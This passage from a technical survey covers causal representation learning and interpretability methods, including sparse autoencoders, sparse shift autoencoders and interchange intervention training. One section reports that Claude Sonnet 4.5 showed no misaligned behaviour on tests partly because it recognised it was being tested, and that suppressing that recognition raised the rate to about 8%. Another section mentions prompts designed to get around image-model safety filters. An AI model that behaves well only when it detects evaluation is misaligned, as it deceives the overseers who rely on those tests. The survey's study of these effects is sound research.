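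The scene and the constraint stayed the same, so these differences must come from training. A low score can therefore reflect the training task as much as the causal theory. But even the best task left the variables far from separated. If the ball scene still had only four views, as in the original *CausalVerse* test, a false assumption may have limited every version.

Every run in the tables uses a causal constraint, so the tables don't show how much the constraints contributed. In the original test, a different contrastive method had an MCC of only 0.29 on the ball scene. This is weak evidence that the constraint helps, because the two studies may differ in other ways that matter. Li and colleagues don't yet have a theory of which task suits which constraint.

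### Replies and later work with real data

Locatello and colleagues discussed the tunnel results with Gamella's team, who then corrected their paper to clarify that different settings give different images and to remove a mistaken statement about R². The corrected paper still reports that all three methods failed to recover the variables consistently.

Yao, Locatello and others also proposed a score for such tests. T-MEX, described earlier, measures whether a learned variable depends on anything besides the variable it is supposed to represent. They tried it on real videos of ants, some of which had been randomly chosen for exposure to a pathogen. They wanted to estimate how exposure affects grooming, using a network to recognise grooming in each frame.

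Even an accurate network can give a wrong estimate of the effect of exposure. Suppose ants groom in 20% of frames whether or not they were exposed, and half the frames show exposed ants. If the network mislabels as grooming 5% of the frames in which exposed ants aren't grooming, and makes no other errors, it is 98% accurate. But its labels show grooming in 24% of frames for exposed ants and 20% for the rest, even though exposure has no effect. T-MEX can detect this error because the network's output depends on exposure even when the ants' true behaviour is the same.

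Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 networks and compared those that were more than 80% accurate. Among these, networks that passed the T-MEX test gave less biased estimates of the effect on average (p = 0.0047). This is a useful result on real data, but the networks learned from human labels for grooming, so it doesn't show that a method can find causal variables without labels.

Some later studies use the tunnel's data for different tasks. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results in recovering the causal graph among the tunnel's measured variables. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how the red LED affects a light sensor when the polarisers' angles are hidden. Both start from numerical measurements, so neither has to find the variables in images.

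High scores on images are still easier to get when the scenes are rendered. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports R² of 0.959 and 0.998 for two groups of variables in Causal3DIdent images, but these scores don't measure whether the network separated the variables.

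## Learning explanatory variables for a model already trained

The methods tested on the light tunnel are designed to recover the causes of an image. To explain a classifier, it may be enough to find variables that affect its output, even if they don't match the causes in the scene. Several methods leave the trained model unchanged and train a second network to produce such variables. Researchers can then change a variable and run the original model to see how its output changes. But the model's weights don't determine a single correct set of variables, so the variables found depend on the second network's training objective and data.

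### Autoencoders inside an image classifier

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, wanted to explain image classifiers in terms of things like heads and feet. They argue that there is no special reason to use a network's own units as the variables. Someone could insert two layers into a network, with the second exactly undoing the first. The network's output would stay the same, but the activations between the two layers could be any invertible linear mixture of the earlier ones.

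They therefore trained autoencoders on the activations of several layers. Each encoder c turns a layer's activations a into a set of feature maps, which are images showing where in the photograph something appears. A decoder d turns the maps back into activations. The loss is

L = λ₁‖d(c(a)) − a‖₁ + λ₂ KL(r(a) ‖ r(d(c(a)))) + λ₃L_int

The first term measures errors in the reconstructed activations. In the second, r is the rest of the network, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the reconstruction changes the classifier's output. This term has a much larger weight than the first, so the autoencoder can alter activations in ways that don't affect the classification. L_int favours maps that are sparse, smooth and independent of one another. The researchers adjusted the weights until the maps looked reasonable to them.

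To build a causal model, they ran the network on many images and switched off each map with probability 0.1. They averaged each map over the image and sorted the averages into two groups, making each map a variable with two values. Then they fitted a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its parents. Each map has arrows from all the maps of the previous autoencoder. They didn't need to discover this graph, because the network computes its layers in a known order.

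They scored each map by its expected causal effect. This is the change in the probability of the network's output when the map is set to a value, averaged over the map's possible values and weighted by how probable each value is given the output. In an invented example, a map is high in half of all images. The network reports a pedestrian 90% of the time if the map is high and 10% of the time if it is low, whether or not somebody set it. Without intervention, the network reports a pedestrian 50% of the time, so setting the map to high raises the probability by 40 percentage points and setting it to low reduces it by 40. If the network has reported a pedestrian, the map was high with probability 0.9, so the expected effect is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32.

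In a pedestrian detector, a map that seemed to show a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097, while one that seemed to show feet had an expected effect of only 0.0007. This suggests that visible feet hardly affect the detector's output. In a bird classifier, Harradon and colleagues found maps that seemed to respond to heads and to body colour.

The names of these maps are the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers chose the names by looking at photographs that produced similar maps, and didn't report testing them, for example by removing the feet from a photograph. Switching off an entire map could also produce activations that no photograph would. The researchers expected the autoencoder to keep the decoded activations realistic, but didn't report testing this.

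### A generator for the features that change the label

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, made their variables visible by generating images. Their generator g takes two sets of random numbers, α and β, and produces an image, which the classifier then labels. They trained the generator to maximise

I(α; Y) + λD(p(g(α, β)), p(X))

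where Y is the classifier's output and X a real image. The mutual information I(α; Y) measures how much α reveals about the output. If α has two equally likely values and always determines which of two labels the classifier gives, I(α; Y) is 1 bit. If the label matches α only 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, and if α has no effect, it is 0.

Mutual information usually measures correlation, but here it also measures the causal influence of α on the output. Because α has no causes and is independent of β, nothing can confound α and the output, so conditioning on α gives the same result as setting it.

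D measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Without it, the generator could change the label by producing images unlike anything in the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare this to telling loan applicants that the bank would have approved their loan if they had made a negative number of late payments.

The method works without human labels but requires the classifier's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the pixels. Few companies that offer a model over the internet provide its gradients.

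For a simple linear classifier, the objective provably gives the expected answer. If the classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and the data are equally spread in all directions, α changes the image in the direction of those weights, and β changes it only in perpendicular directions. For a classifier that responds only when two conditions hold at once, the explanation depends partly on λ, a weight that the researcher chooses. Two α factors both move the image towards meeting both conditions when λ is small, but become perpendicular when it is larger.

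O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the method on a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, using one α factor and seven β factors. Changing α opened or closed the loops that set the digits apart, which changed the network's label. Changing the β factors altered the slant or thickness of the strokes but not the label. Methods that highlight important pixels can't separate these two kinds of factors, just as LIME and SHAP couldn't separate wing shape from wing pattern.

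A second test used two α factors and four β factors for pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. Replacing an α factor with a random value made the classifier much less accurate, while replacing a β factor barely changed its accuracy.

With two α factors, though, the objective doesn't determine what each one means, because we can rotate them, like size and brightness in the earlier example, without changing their total information about the label. The method can therefore achieve its main aim of separating what matters to the classifier from what doesn't, but it recovers the α factors only as a block.

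The generator also can't reveal a feature it can't produce. If a classifier relied on faint camera noise and the generator produced only clean images, none of the factors would show this. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that a generator with too little capacity may give less useful explanations. They also acknowledge that an explanation built from neural networks could give people false confidence.

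### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, the most popular method of this type is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It re-expresses a model's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write its loss as

E[‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖²] + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

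Here a is the vector of activations, φ is the encoder and ψ is the decoder. The first term measures reconstruction error. The second sums the features' absolute values, which favours solutions where most features are zero.

Sparsity can make features easier to interpret because most concepts, such as tax law or the French language, are absent from most texts. If each feature corresponds to one concept, only a few features need to be active for any given text, and a person can guess what a feature stands for by comparing the texts that activate it.

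Suppose that French text adds 1 to the first of two activations, and tax law adds 1 to the second. One autoencoder has a feature for each concept. Another has one feature for the sum of the two activations and one for their difference, with both directions scaled to length 1. Both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly, so their training losses can differ only in the sparsity penalty.

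| Texts in the data | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Each has one concept, never both | 1 | 1.41 |
| Each has both concepts | 2 | 1.41 |

The loss is lower for the separate features if the concepts appear separately, but lower for the rotated features if the concepts always appear together, because a single "French tax law" feature can then represent every text. In that case, the autoencoder with the lowest loss doesn't have a separate feature for each concept.

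Real data lie between these extremes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that many different sets of sparse features can have similar losses. A low loss therefore shows that a set of features describes the activations compactly, but not that it is the only set that does. The problem is worse without a sparsity penalty, because the general impossibility result for unlabelled data also applies to activations.

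Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then test whether the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite work in which descriptions scored well on this test even for features with no meaningful structure behind them. An accurate description also shows only when a feature is active, not what it causes the model to do.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

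In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) train on differences between texts to make the features unique. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three. Training doesn't require anyone to label which concepts changed.

The method assumes that the model represents concepts linearly, z = Ac, where z is the activation vector at the end of a text, c lists the values of the concepts, and A is unknown. Subtracting the vectors of two texts gives

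δz = Aδc

Concepts with the same value in both texts cancel out. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) then has a linear encoder r and decoder q, up to added constants, which it trains by solving

minimise E‖δz − q(r(δz))‖² subject to E‖r(δz)‖₀ ≤ β

The symbol ‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries, so the constraint limits the average number of concepts that may change per pair. This count is hard to optimise, so in practice the researchers limit the sum of absolute values instead.

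They prove that the exact version recovers the concept changes up to order and scale, under these assumptions:

- The model represents concepts linearly.
- No varying concept's direction in the activations is a combination of the others' directions. This means there can't be more varying concepts than activation dimensions.
- The changes are varied enough to cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
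- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include, between them, changes to every other varying concept.
- Given which concepts change, the sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution.

The theorem also requires the right number of features and a β equal to the true average number of changes.

The proof first shows that a perfect reconstruction can differ from the true changes only by an invertible linear mixture. The sparsity constraint then rules out every mixture except a reordering or rescaling. Suppose the texts vary in language and grammatical gender, with changes δ₁ and δ₂, and we compare these changes with the mixed variables δ₁ + δ₂ and δ₂. Each row below covers a third of the pairs.

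| What changes | Non-zero true variables | Non-zero mixed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 1 | 1 |
| Gender only | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 |

Setting β to 1.33 excludes the mixed variables. But if language and gender change together in every pair, both averages are 2, and the constraint can't distinguish the two descriptions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every change of sentiment comes with a change of topic, an SSAE won't recover either one separately, no matter how many pairs it's trained on. The remedy is to find pairs in which one changes without the other.

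The theorem allows most concepts to differ within a pair. With three concepts, it is enough that some pairs differ in the first two, some in the last two, and some in the first and third. The concepts can also be correlated. These conditions are much weaker than the ones Brehmer and colleagues place on their image pairs, but the theorem doesn't recover a causal graph among the concepts.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues say that pairs are easy to obtain, for example by matching sentences from Wikipedia. But arbitrary pairs could violate the second assumption, because almost any concept might differ between two unrelated sentences. The researchers suggest that a model may represent billions of concepts, while its activations typically have around a thousand dimensions.

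### How well the shifts recover concepts

Their main experiments used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The first four datasets below consist of simple word pairs, and the others are existing sets of realistic texts. GemmaScope is a collection of ordinary SAEs, and the linear probe is a simple classifier trained on concept labels. The scores are MCCs.

| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope | Linear probe (uses labels) |
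|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, both can change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's advantage was largest for correlated concepts, where in theory differences between texts should help most. On realistic texts, the advantage was usually small, and the linear probe was much better on three of the four datasets. The biography scores also varied a lot between runs, with a reported spread of 0.21 around the average. The SSAEs had as many features as the activations had dimensions, and having many features can raise the MCC through chance matches.

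The researchers then used the features for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Using words for occupations, they learned a vector that changes English to French, then tested it on words for household objects. The SSAE vector still worked on the new words, while vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. In another test, an SSAE vector made the model use female pronouns in texts about typically male professions, and it worked at a lower strength than the GemmaScope vector. Although the SSAE had learned its features without labels, the researchers needed gender labels to find the vector for the pronoun test, picking the feature that best matched them.

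One result complicates the case for identifiability, because better recovery of the concepts didn't always mean better control of the model. When the researchers gave the SSAE more features than there were varying concepts, its MCC fell substantially but its steering became more accurate. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues don't claim that SSAEs are better than SAEs in general, and they say that large-scale tests remain to be done.

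The theorem shows that the activations contain one particular set of concept changes, but even a perfectly recovered concept might not affect the model's behaviour. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene on the features and run the rest of the model.

### Simplicity as an assumption

Image generators raise the same question of uniqueness. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with causal minimality, the assumption that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. The paper studies diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps to produce an image. The early steps largely determine the overall layout, and the later ones add detail.

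Their causal model has several levels of concepts. Unusually, the arrows run from parts to wholes, so wheels, a frame and handlebars determine whether there is a bicycle:

V_l := g(V_{l+1})

V_l contains the concepts at one level, and V_{l+1} contains the more detailed concepts below it. Knowing that an image shows a bicycle makes its parts dependent, since they must fit together. This is called selection. A model with arrows from the bicycle to its parts would need many extra arrows among the parts to produce the same coordination, so Kong and colleagues consider the selection model simpler.

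It is debatable whether these arrows are causal. Chalupka and colleagues argue that pixels constitute a picture's features rather than cause them, and the same argument may apply to wheels and bicycles.

The identifiability theorem has four main conditions:

- The image determines all the concepts, through a smooth invertible function once independent noise is included.
- The probability distributions are smooth.
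- The parts respond in sufficiently different ways to changes in the whole.
- For each part, there is a set of wholes that have only that part in common.

To illustrate the last condition, suppose a bicycle consists of wheels and handlebars, and a cart consists of wheels and a box. They share only the wheels, which helps to identify wheels as a separate concept. Kong and colleagues give the opposite example: if a knight and a horse always appear together, a model would learn them as a single concept. It would need some images of one without the other to separate them. Correlated language concepts cause the same problem for SSAEs.

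The theorem compares the true model with another that produces the same data. If the other model meets the first two conditions and no concept in it has more direct causes than the corresponding true concept, both models have the same concepts at every level, up to order and invertible rescaling. The proof starts with the text prompt. Each word identifies the group of visual concepts that it influences, and the overlaps between groups separate the individual concepts. The concepts found at one level are then used in the same way to identify those at the next.

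In practice, Kong and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, at early, middle and late denoising steps. They then used the PC algorithm to infer a causal graph over the features. The SAE's sparsity only approximates the theorem's condition, because the theorem limits the number of arrows into each concept, while an SAE limits the number of features active at once. PC also assumes that there are no latent confounders.

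For images of cats, an early-step feature covered the whole face, a middle-step feature its centre, and two late-step features the eyes and the mouth. On average, the most active feature affected 53% of the image at the early step, 30% at the middle step and 27% at the late step. Switching off that feature changed the image by 0.220, 0.020 and 0.002 respectively, on a measure of visible difference. These results support the idea that features at different steps represent different levels of detail.

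The researchers also used the features to remove nudity from generated images. On P4D, a set of prompts designed to get around safety measures, the rate at which a detector found nudity fell from 98.7% to 0.7%. The method had the lowest rate on two of the four sets of prompts, and at least one competing method beat it on the other two, although the paper describes it as best on all four. Images for ordinary prompts remained about as good as before.

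None of these tests can confirm the theorem, because nobody knows the true concepts in Stable Diffusion. The tests show that the features are useful for controlling the model, but other sets of features might work just as well. The graph also depended on how sparse the researchers made the SAEs. It was too dense to interpret when sparsity was low, and it left out parts of the cat's face when sparsity was too high. The researchers chose a level in between, without an independent way to check that it was right.

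### Do interpretability papers claim too much?

In a position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence supports. For example, if a simple classifier can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, that shows only an association. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, that is evidence about the effect of an intervention. Neither result shows that the activations are the only mechanism for refusal. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are measuring, which interventions they mean, and which other explanations their evidence can't rule out.

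To see how common such overstatement is, they examined 186 claims in 50 papers. They assigned each claim's method and wording separate levels in Pearl's hierarchy. Words such as "encodes" and "represents" counted as the highest level, as did calling something "the circuit" for a task. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording above the level of the method (41.1% by one level and 12.4% by two).

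This figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the original classifications under human oversight. When seven language models repeated the task with fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5 itself gave 42%. Their agreement about the wording fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The sample of papers wasn't a formal cross-section of the field. A fact-check of 43 claims found no errors in 84%, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

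The scoring also counted a claim that a model "may encode" a concept the same as a claim that it does. It took "encodes" literally, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a concept can be predicted from the activations. The position paper's own checklist for authors contradicts this by classifying "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. After the researchers reclassified 12 claims that rested only on conventional wording, the share with a gap fell to 47%. The study is reasonable evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous, but, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

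### Uniqueness or usefulness

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead propose judging interpretability methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a more important goal. A method that helps detect deception or uncover a model's hidden goal has value even if researchers understand only part of the model.

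Nanda and colleagues came to this view through their experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and measured progress by how well the features reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, but they say they learned much more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. SAEs did help researchers discover unexpected things, such as a model's internal signals for whether it knows about a person or place. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, collecting data about it directly worked better.

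Their main example concerns Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on these tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Subtracting the vector revealed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, even though nobody had shown that the vector was unique.

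Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They see the poor performance of SAE classifiers on unfamiliar data as an example of this problem. The training data were compatible with several sets of features, and nothing ensured that the SAE had found the set that would generalize. In their view, researchers can use an identifiability theorem to learn which assumption to check and what kind of failure to expect if that assumption is false.

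In the Sonnet example, subtracting the vector might have raised the misalignment rate by reducing the model's awareness of being tested, or by changing its behaviour in some other way. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core part of the problem.

Nanda and colleagues also warn against relying too much on a proxy. A lie detector might do well on a test by catching only models that explicitly write that they should lie, but miss more careful deception. They recommend regularly checking how the proxy could differ from the real goal, testing on different data, and replacing the proxy if necessary. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of their post, still considers over-reliance on proxies the main risk of the approach. Nanda and colleagues don't object to theory or complicated methods, as long as these eventually help with a practical task.

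Both sides agree that low reconstruction error is not enough evidence, and both want tests on unfamiliar data. They disagree about whether researchers also need an argument that their variables are unique. Such an argument would be worthwhile if researchers could use it to predict which methods will fail before anyone tries them, but Joshi, Mueller and colleagues say this remains to be tested. The evidence from SSAE steering experiments is mixed so far.

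## Training a network to follow a given causal model

Researchers can choose a set of causal variables first and then train a network to use them, which makes it matter less whether that set is unique. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training (IIT). Researchers write a causal model of the task, then adjust the network's weights until it responds to interventions as the causal model predicts.

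### Swapping internal states

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, the base, while replacing part of its internal state with the state produced by another input, the source. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the causal model first adds two of them to get S, then adds the third. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the causal model takes S = 4 + 5 = 9 from the source and 3 from the base, so its output is 12. If certain units in the network represent S, copying their values from the source run into the base run should change the network's output from 6 to 12.

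IIT uses this test as a training target:

1. Write a high-level causal model C of the task, such as S := a + b and output := S + c.
2. Assign each intermediate variable V to a part of the network, Π(V), such as particular units in one layer.
3. Pick a base and a source, and perform the same interchange intervention on the causal model and on the network N.
4. Treat the causal model's output as the correct answer, and adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to that answer.

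For one variable, the loss is

L = Σ_{b,s} Loss(IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)))

where b is the base, s is the source and IntInv is the output after the swap. The copied values come from a run of the same network, so weights below the swap receive two corrections, one from each run.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. If it is 100% over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen assignment. Every source with the same value of V then has the same effect on the output, so interventions on V are unambiguous.

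Geiger and colleagues prove that a loss of zero guarantees this. No term in the loss can be negative, so a total of zero means that every term is zero and every pair of outputs matches. The guarantee covers swaps of one variable at a time. It also requires the loss to be zero on every possible pair of inputs, but researchers can usually test only a sample.

### A network that computes "and"

A tiny network shows how correct answers can hide the wrong internal structure. It takes two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and should report "true" only if both are true. The causal model has one intermediate variable for each input, V₁ := x₁ and V₂ := x₂, and outputs "V₁ and V₂". The network computes

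- h₁ := 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ := 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
- y := h₁ + h₂ − 1

and reports "true" if y is above zero.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

All four answers are correct. Now assign V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂, and take (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source. Swapping V₁ makes it true, and V₂ is already true in the base, so the causal model's answer is "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.45 from the source and h₂ is 0.50 from the base, which gives

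y = 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05

and the answer "false".

The network fails because each hidden unit also depends slightly on the other input. When both inputs are true, these two cross-connections add 0.05 each, and without them y would not be above zero. The swap above removes both contributions.

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, so with two variables there are 32 possible interchange interventions. The network gets six of them wrong. In two of these, both contributions are missing and y is −0.05. In the other four, one contribution is missing and y is exactly 0, which is not enough for "true". The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%.

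Geiger and colleagues then make a single training update on the failing pair, which changes the network to

- h₁ := 0.5012x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ := 0.05x₁ + 0.5512x₂
- y := 1.0231h₁ + 1.0256h₂ − 0.9488

The same swap now gives

y = 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488 ≈ 0.129

so the answer is "true". All 32 swaps now give the right answer, as do the four ordinary inputs.

The update left the cross-connection weights at 0.05 because the cross-connections' inputs were 0 in this pair. So h₁ still contains a trace of x₂, although the trace no longer changes any answer. The loss is still above zero, which shows that a causal model can be an abstraction of a network before the loss reaches zero.

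### Pointing at digits

In the first of three larger experiments, each image contained four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determined which of the others was the answer: 0 to 3 meant the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at the bottom right. The test required the network to handle these combinations of digit and position.

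The causal model had one variable for each digit. Geiger and colleagues assigned each variable to the quarter of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, corresponding to the digit's position in the image. Because all four variables represent digits, they could also copy states between positions, for example from one image's top-left digit to another image's top-right digit. They call this typing the variables.

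They compared IIT with two other ways of using the same causal model. Multi-task training teaches the network to make each digit readable from its quarter of the layer. Data augmentation moves digits between the images themselves and uses the causal model to label the results.

| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange intervention accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
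| Multi-task | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT without typing | 0.09% | 16.88% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01% | 96.64% |

All these networks were over 99% accurate on the training images. IIT without typing had an interchange intervention accuracy of 99.47% on the training data but only 16.88% on the test data. A network can therefore follow a causal model almost perfectly on the inputs it was trained on and still rarely follow it on new ones.

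Most of the improvement probably came from moving digits between positions. Swaps between positions trained the network on internal states that no training image could provide, such as the state for a 2 at the top right. Data augmentation does something similar with images, and it came within about three percentage points of IIT. The augmented network also followed the causal model on 92% of swaps, although its training did not target its internal states. Geiger and colleagues attribute the network's modularity to its convolutions, which keep information from each part of an image in roughly the same place.

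### Navigation and sentences

In the second, harder experiment, a network received a written command and a grid of coloured shapes, and had to produce the actions that would take an agent to the target shape. The causal model first found the target's size, colour and shape in the command, then computed the horizontal and vertical distances to the target. Geiger and colleagues assigned these five variables to slices of two of the network's internal vectors.

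They tested four kinds of unfamiliar case. In one, the network had seen yellow circles and red squares in training but never a command about a yellow square. The table gives the percentage of action sequences that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs.

| Training | New colour combination | New size combination | New direction | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
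| Multi-task | 76.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| IIT | 74.1 | 65.7 | 0.3 | 10.2 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4 | 74.8 | 14.7 | 25.8 |

IIT alone clearly helped with sizes, but did slightly worse than multi-task training on colours and almost always failed when the target lay in a new direction. Combining the two methods gave the best results. Even then, interchange intervention accuracy was only 11.8% for new directions and 8.5% for longer sequences, so the network mostly didn't follow the intended causal model in those cases.

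The third experiment used artificial sentence pairs such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The task was to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model had one intermediate variable, the relation between the verb phrases. Here, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread", which, combined with the rest of each sentence, means that the first sentence contradicts the second.

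Geiger and colleagues assigned the variable to the activations above the first sentence's verb in BERT, a pretrained language model with 12 layers. When they used layer 6 or later, interchange intervention training (IIT) brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy close to 100%. Data augmentation, which swapped verb phrases in the text, gave perfect ordinary accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy.

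The augmented network had therefore learned the task without storing the relation in the chosen place. The score tests only one assignment at a time, so the network might still have computed the relation elsewhere or spread it over several words. But the result shows that training on the right examples is not enough to put a variable where researchers want it.

### Choosing the model and the assignment

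IIT trains a network to follow a causal model that researchers have already chosen. A high score afterwards shows that the training worked, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network would use the same variables or that the causal model is true of the world. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, point out that IIT will train a network to follow the causal model even if that model is wrong.

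The assignment of variables to parts of the network also affects the results. In the digit task, assigning variables to layers near the output didn't work. In the sentence task, the first few layers worked less well than later ones. Geiger and colleagues found that the assignment also made a substantial difference in the navigation task, as did the choice of input pairs. For the sentences, they drew 20 sources for each base and tried to have about half of the swaps change the answer. Researchers currently make such choices by trial and error.

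### Computation outside the assigned parts

A network can pass every test in IIT even though its output also depends on parts that the researchers didn't assign to any variable. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2. Suppose one assigned unit computes 3x + 2, two unassigned units compute x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. If we replace the assigned unit's value with its value from a source s, the output is 3s + 2, as the causal model predicts. But replacing the value of just one unassigned unit also changes the output, which the causal model doesn't predict.

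Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which penalises the network if swapping the state of an unassigned part changes its answer:

L_strict = Σ_{b,s} Loss(y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U))

Here U is an unassigned part and y_b is the correct answer for the base. In the example above, this would push the network to stop using the x and −x units.

They used this strict version to build 86 small transformers with known mechanisms, so that other researchers can test interpretability methods on them. The causal models for 85 of these came from short programs that existing software had converted into transformers. The last followed a simplified account of how the language model GPT-2 predicts which name completes a sentence.

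Under ordinary IIT, unassigned parts often affected the answers even when the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. Under strict IIT, swapping those parts or replacing their activations with averages had little effect, but setting their activations to zero changed some answers. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the intended mechanisms are not entirely the true ones, although many researchers consider zeroing activations an unreliable test. The strict loss also constrains the unassigned parts only on inputs from the task, and each of these transformers runs just one simple algorithm.

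Strict training can also fail altogether. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), a study of how to locate mechanisms in networks, tried to extend this collection with 30 more programs, but only eight were usable. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained transformers didn't reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

### Predicting blood glucose

Esponera and Cinà used IIT to predict blood glucose after breakfast for people with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model came from a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted for preclinical tests of insulin treatments. The model has 13 variables, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver, and they built a network with one module for each.

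The simulator contains feedback loops and runs through many small time steps, while their network makes a single prediction. They therefore compressed time and deleted the terms that made pairs of variables affect each other. They used this simplified simulator as both the causal model and the source of the correct answers. IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after the meal, but the ranges of results overlapped and there were too few data for a statistical test.

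With the original simulator, none of Esponera and Cinà's four network designs improved on every measure at all four times. The best of them also did worse than published models. At 60 minutes its mean squared error was 1,340, compared with 509 for an earlier model tested on only ten patients and 496 for another tested on only one. Esponera and Cinà used only simulated patients, so the results don't show how the method would work in a clinic.

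IIT showed where the network followed the simulator least closely. Its loss has a separate term for each variable, and the terms for glucose in the blood, in other tissues and under the skin were highest. An ordinary prediction error would show only that something had gone wrong.

### Explaining a classifier in words

The causal model in IIT can itself be a neural network. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) leaves an existing classifier unchanged and trains a second network to explain the classifier's decisions in sentences. The classifiers studied take an image and text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive.

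Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector c, and a head, which turns c into a label. The explainer works in three stages:

1. A small network passes c to GPT-2, a language model, which writes an explanation.
2. Another network turns GPT-2's scores for possible words back into a vector.
3. A second head, with the same design as the classifier's, predicts the label from that vector.

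The training loss is

L = L_φ + L_TS + L_IIT + R_match

The first term trains GPT-2 on example explanations, and the second makes the two heads predict the same labels. For the third, the researchers swap the states of a random 20% of the units in both heads and penalise any difference between the resulting outputs. The last term makes the heads' weights similar.

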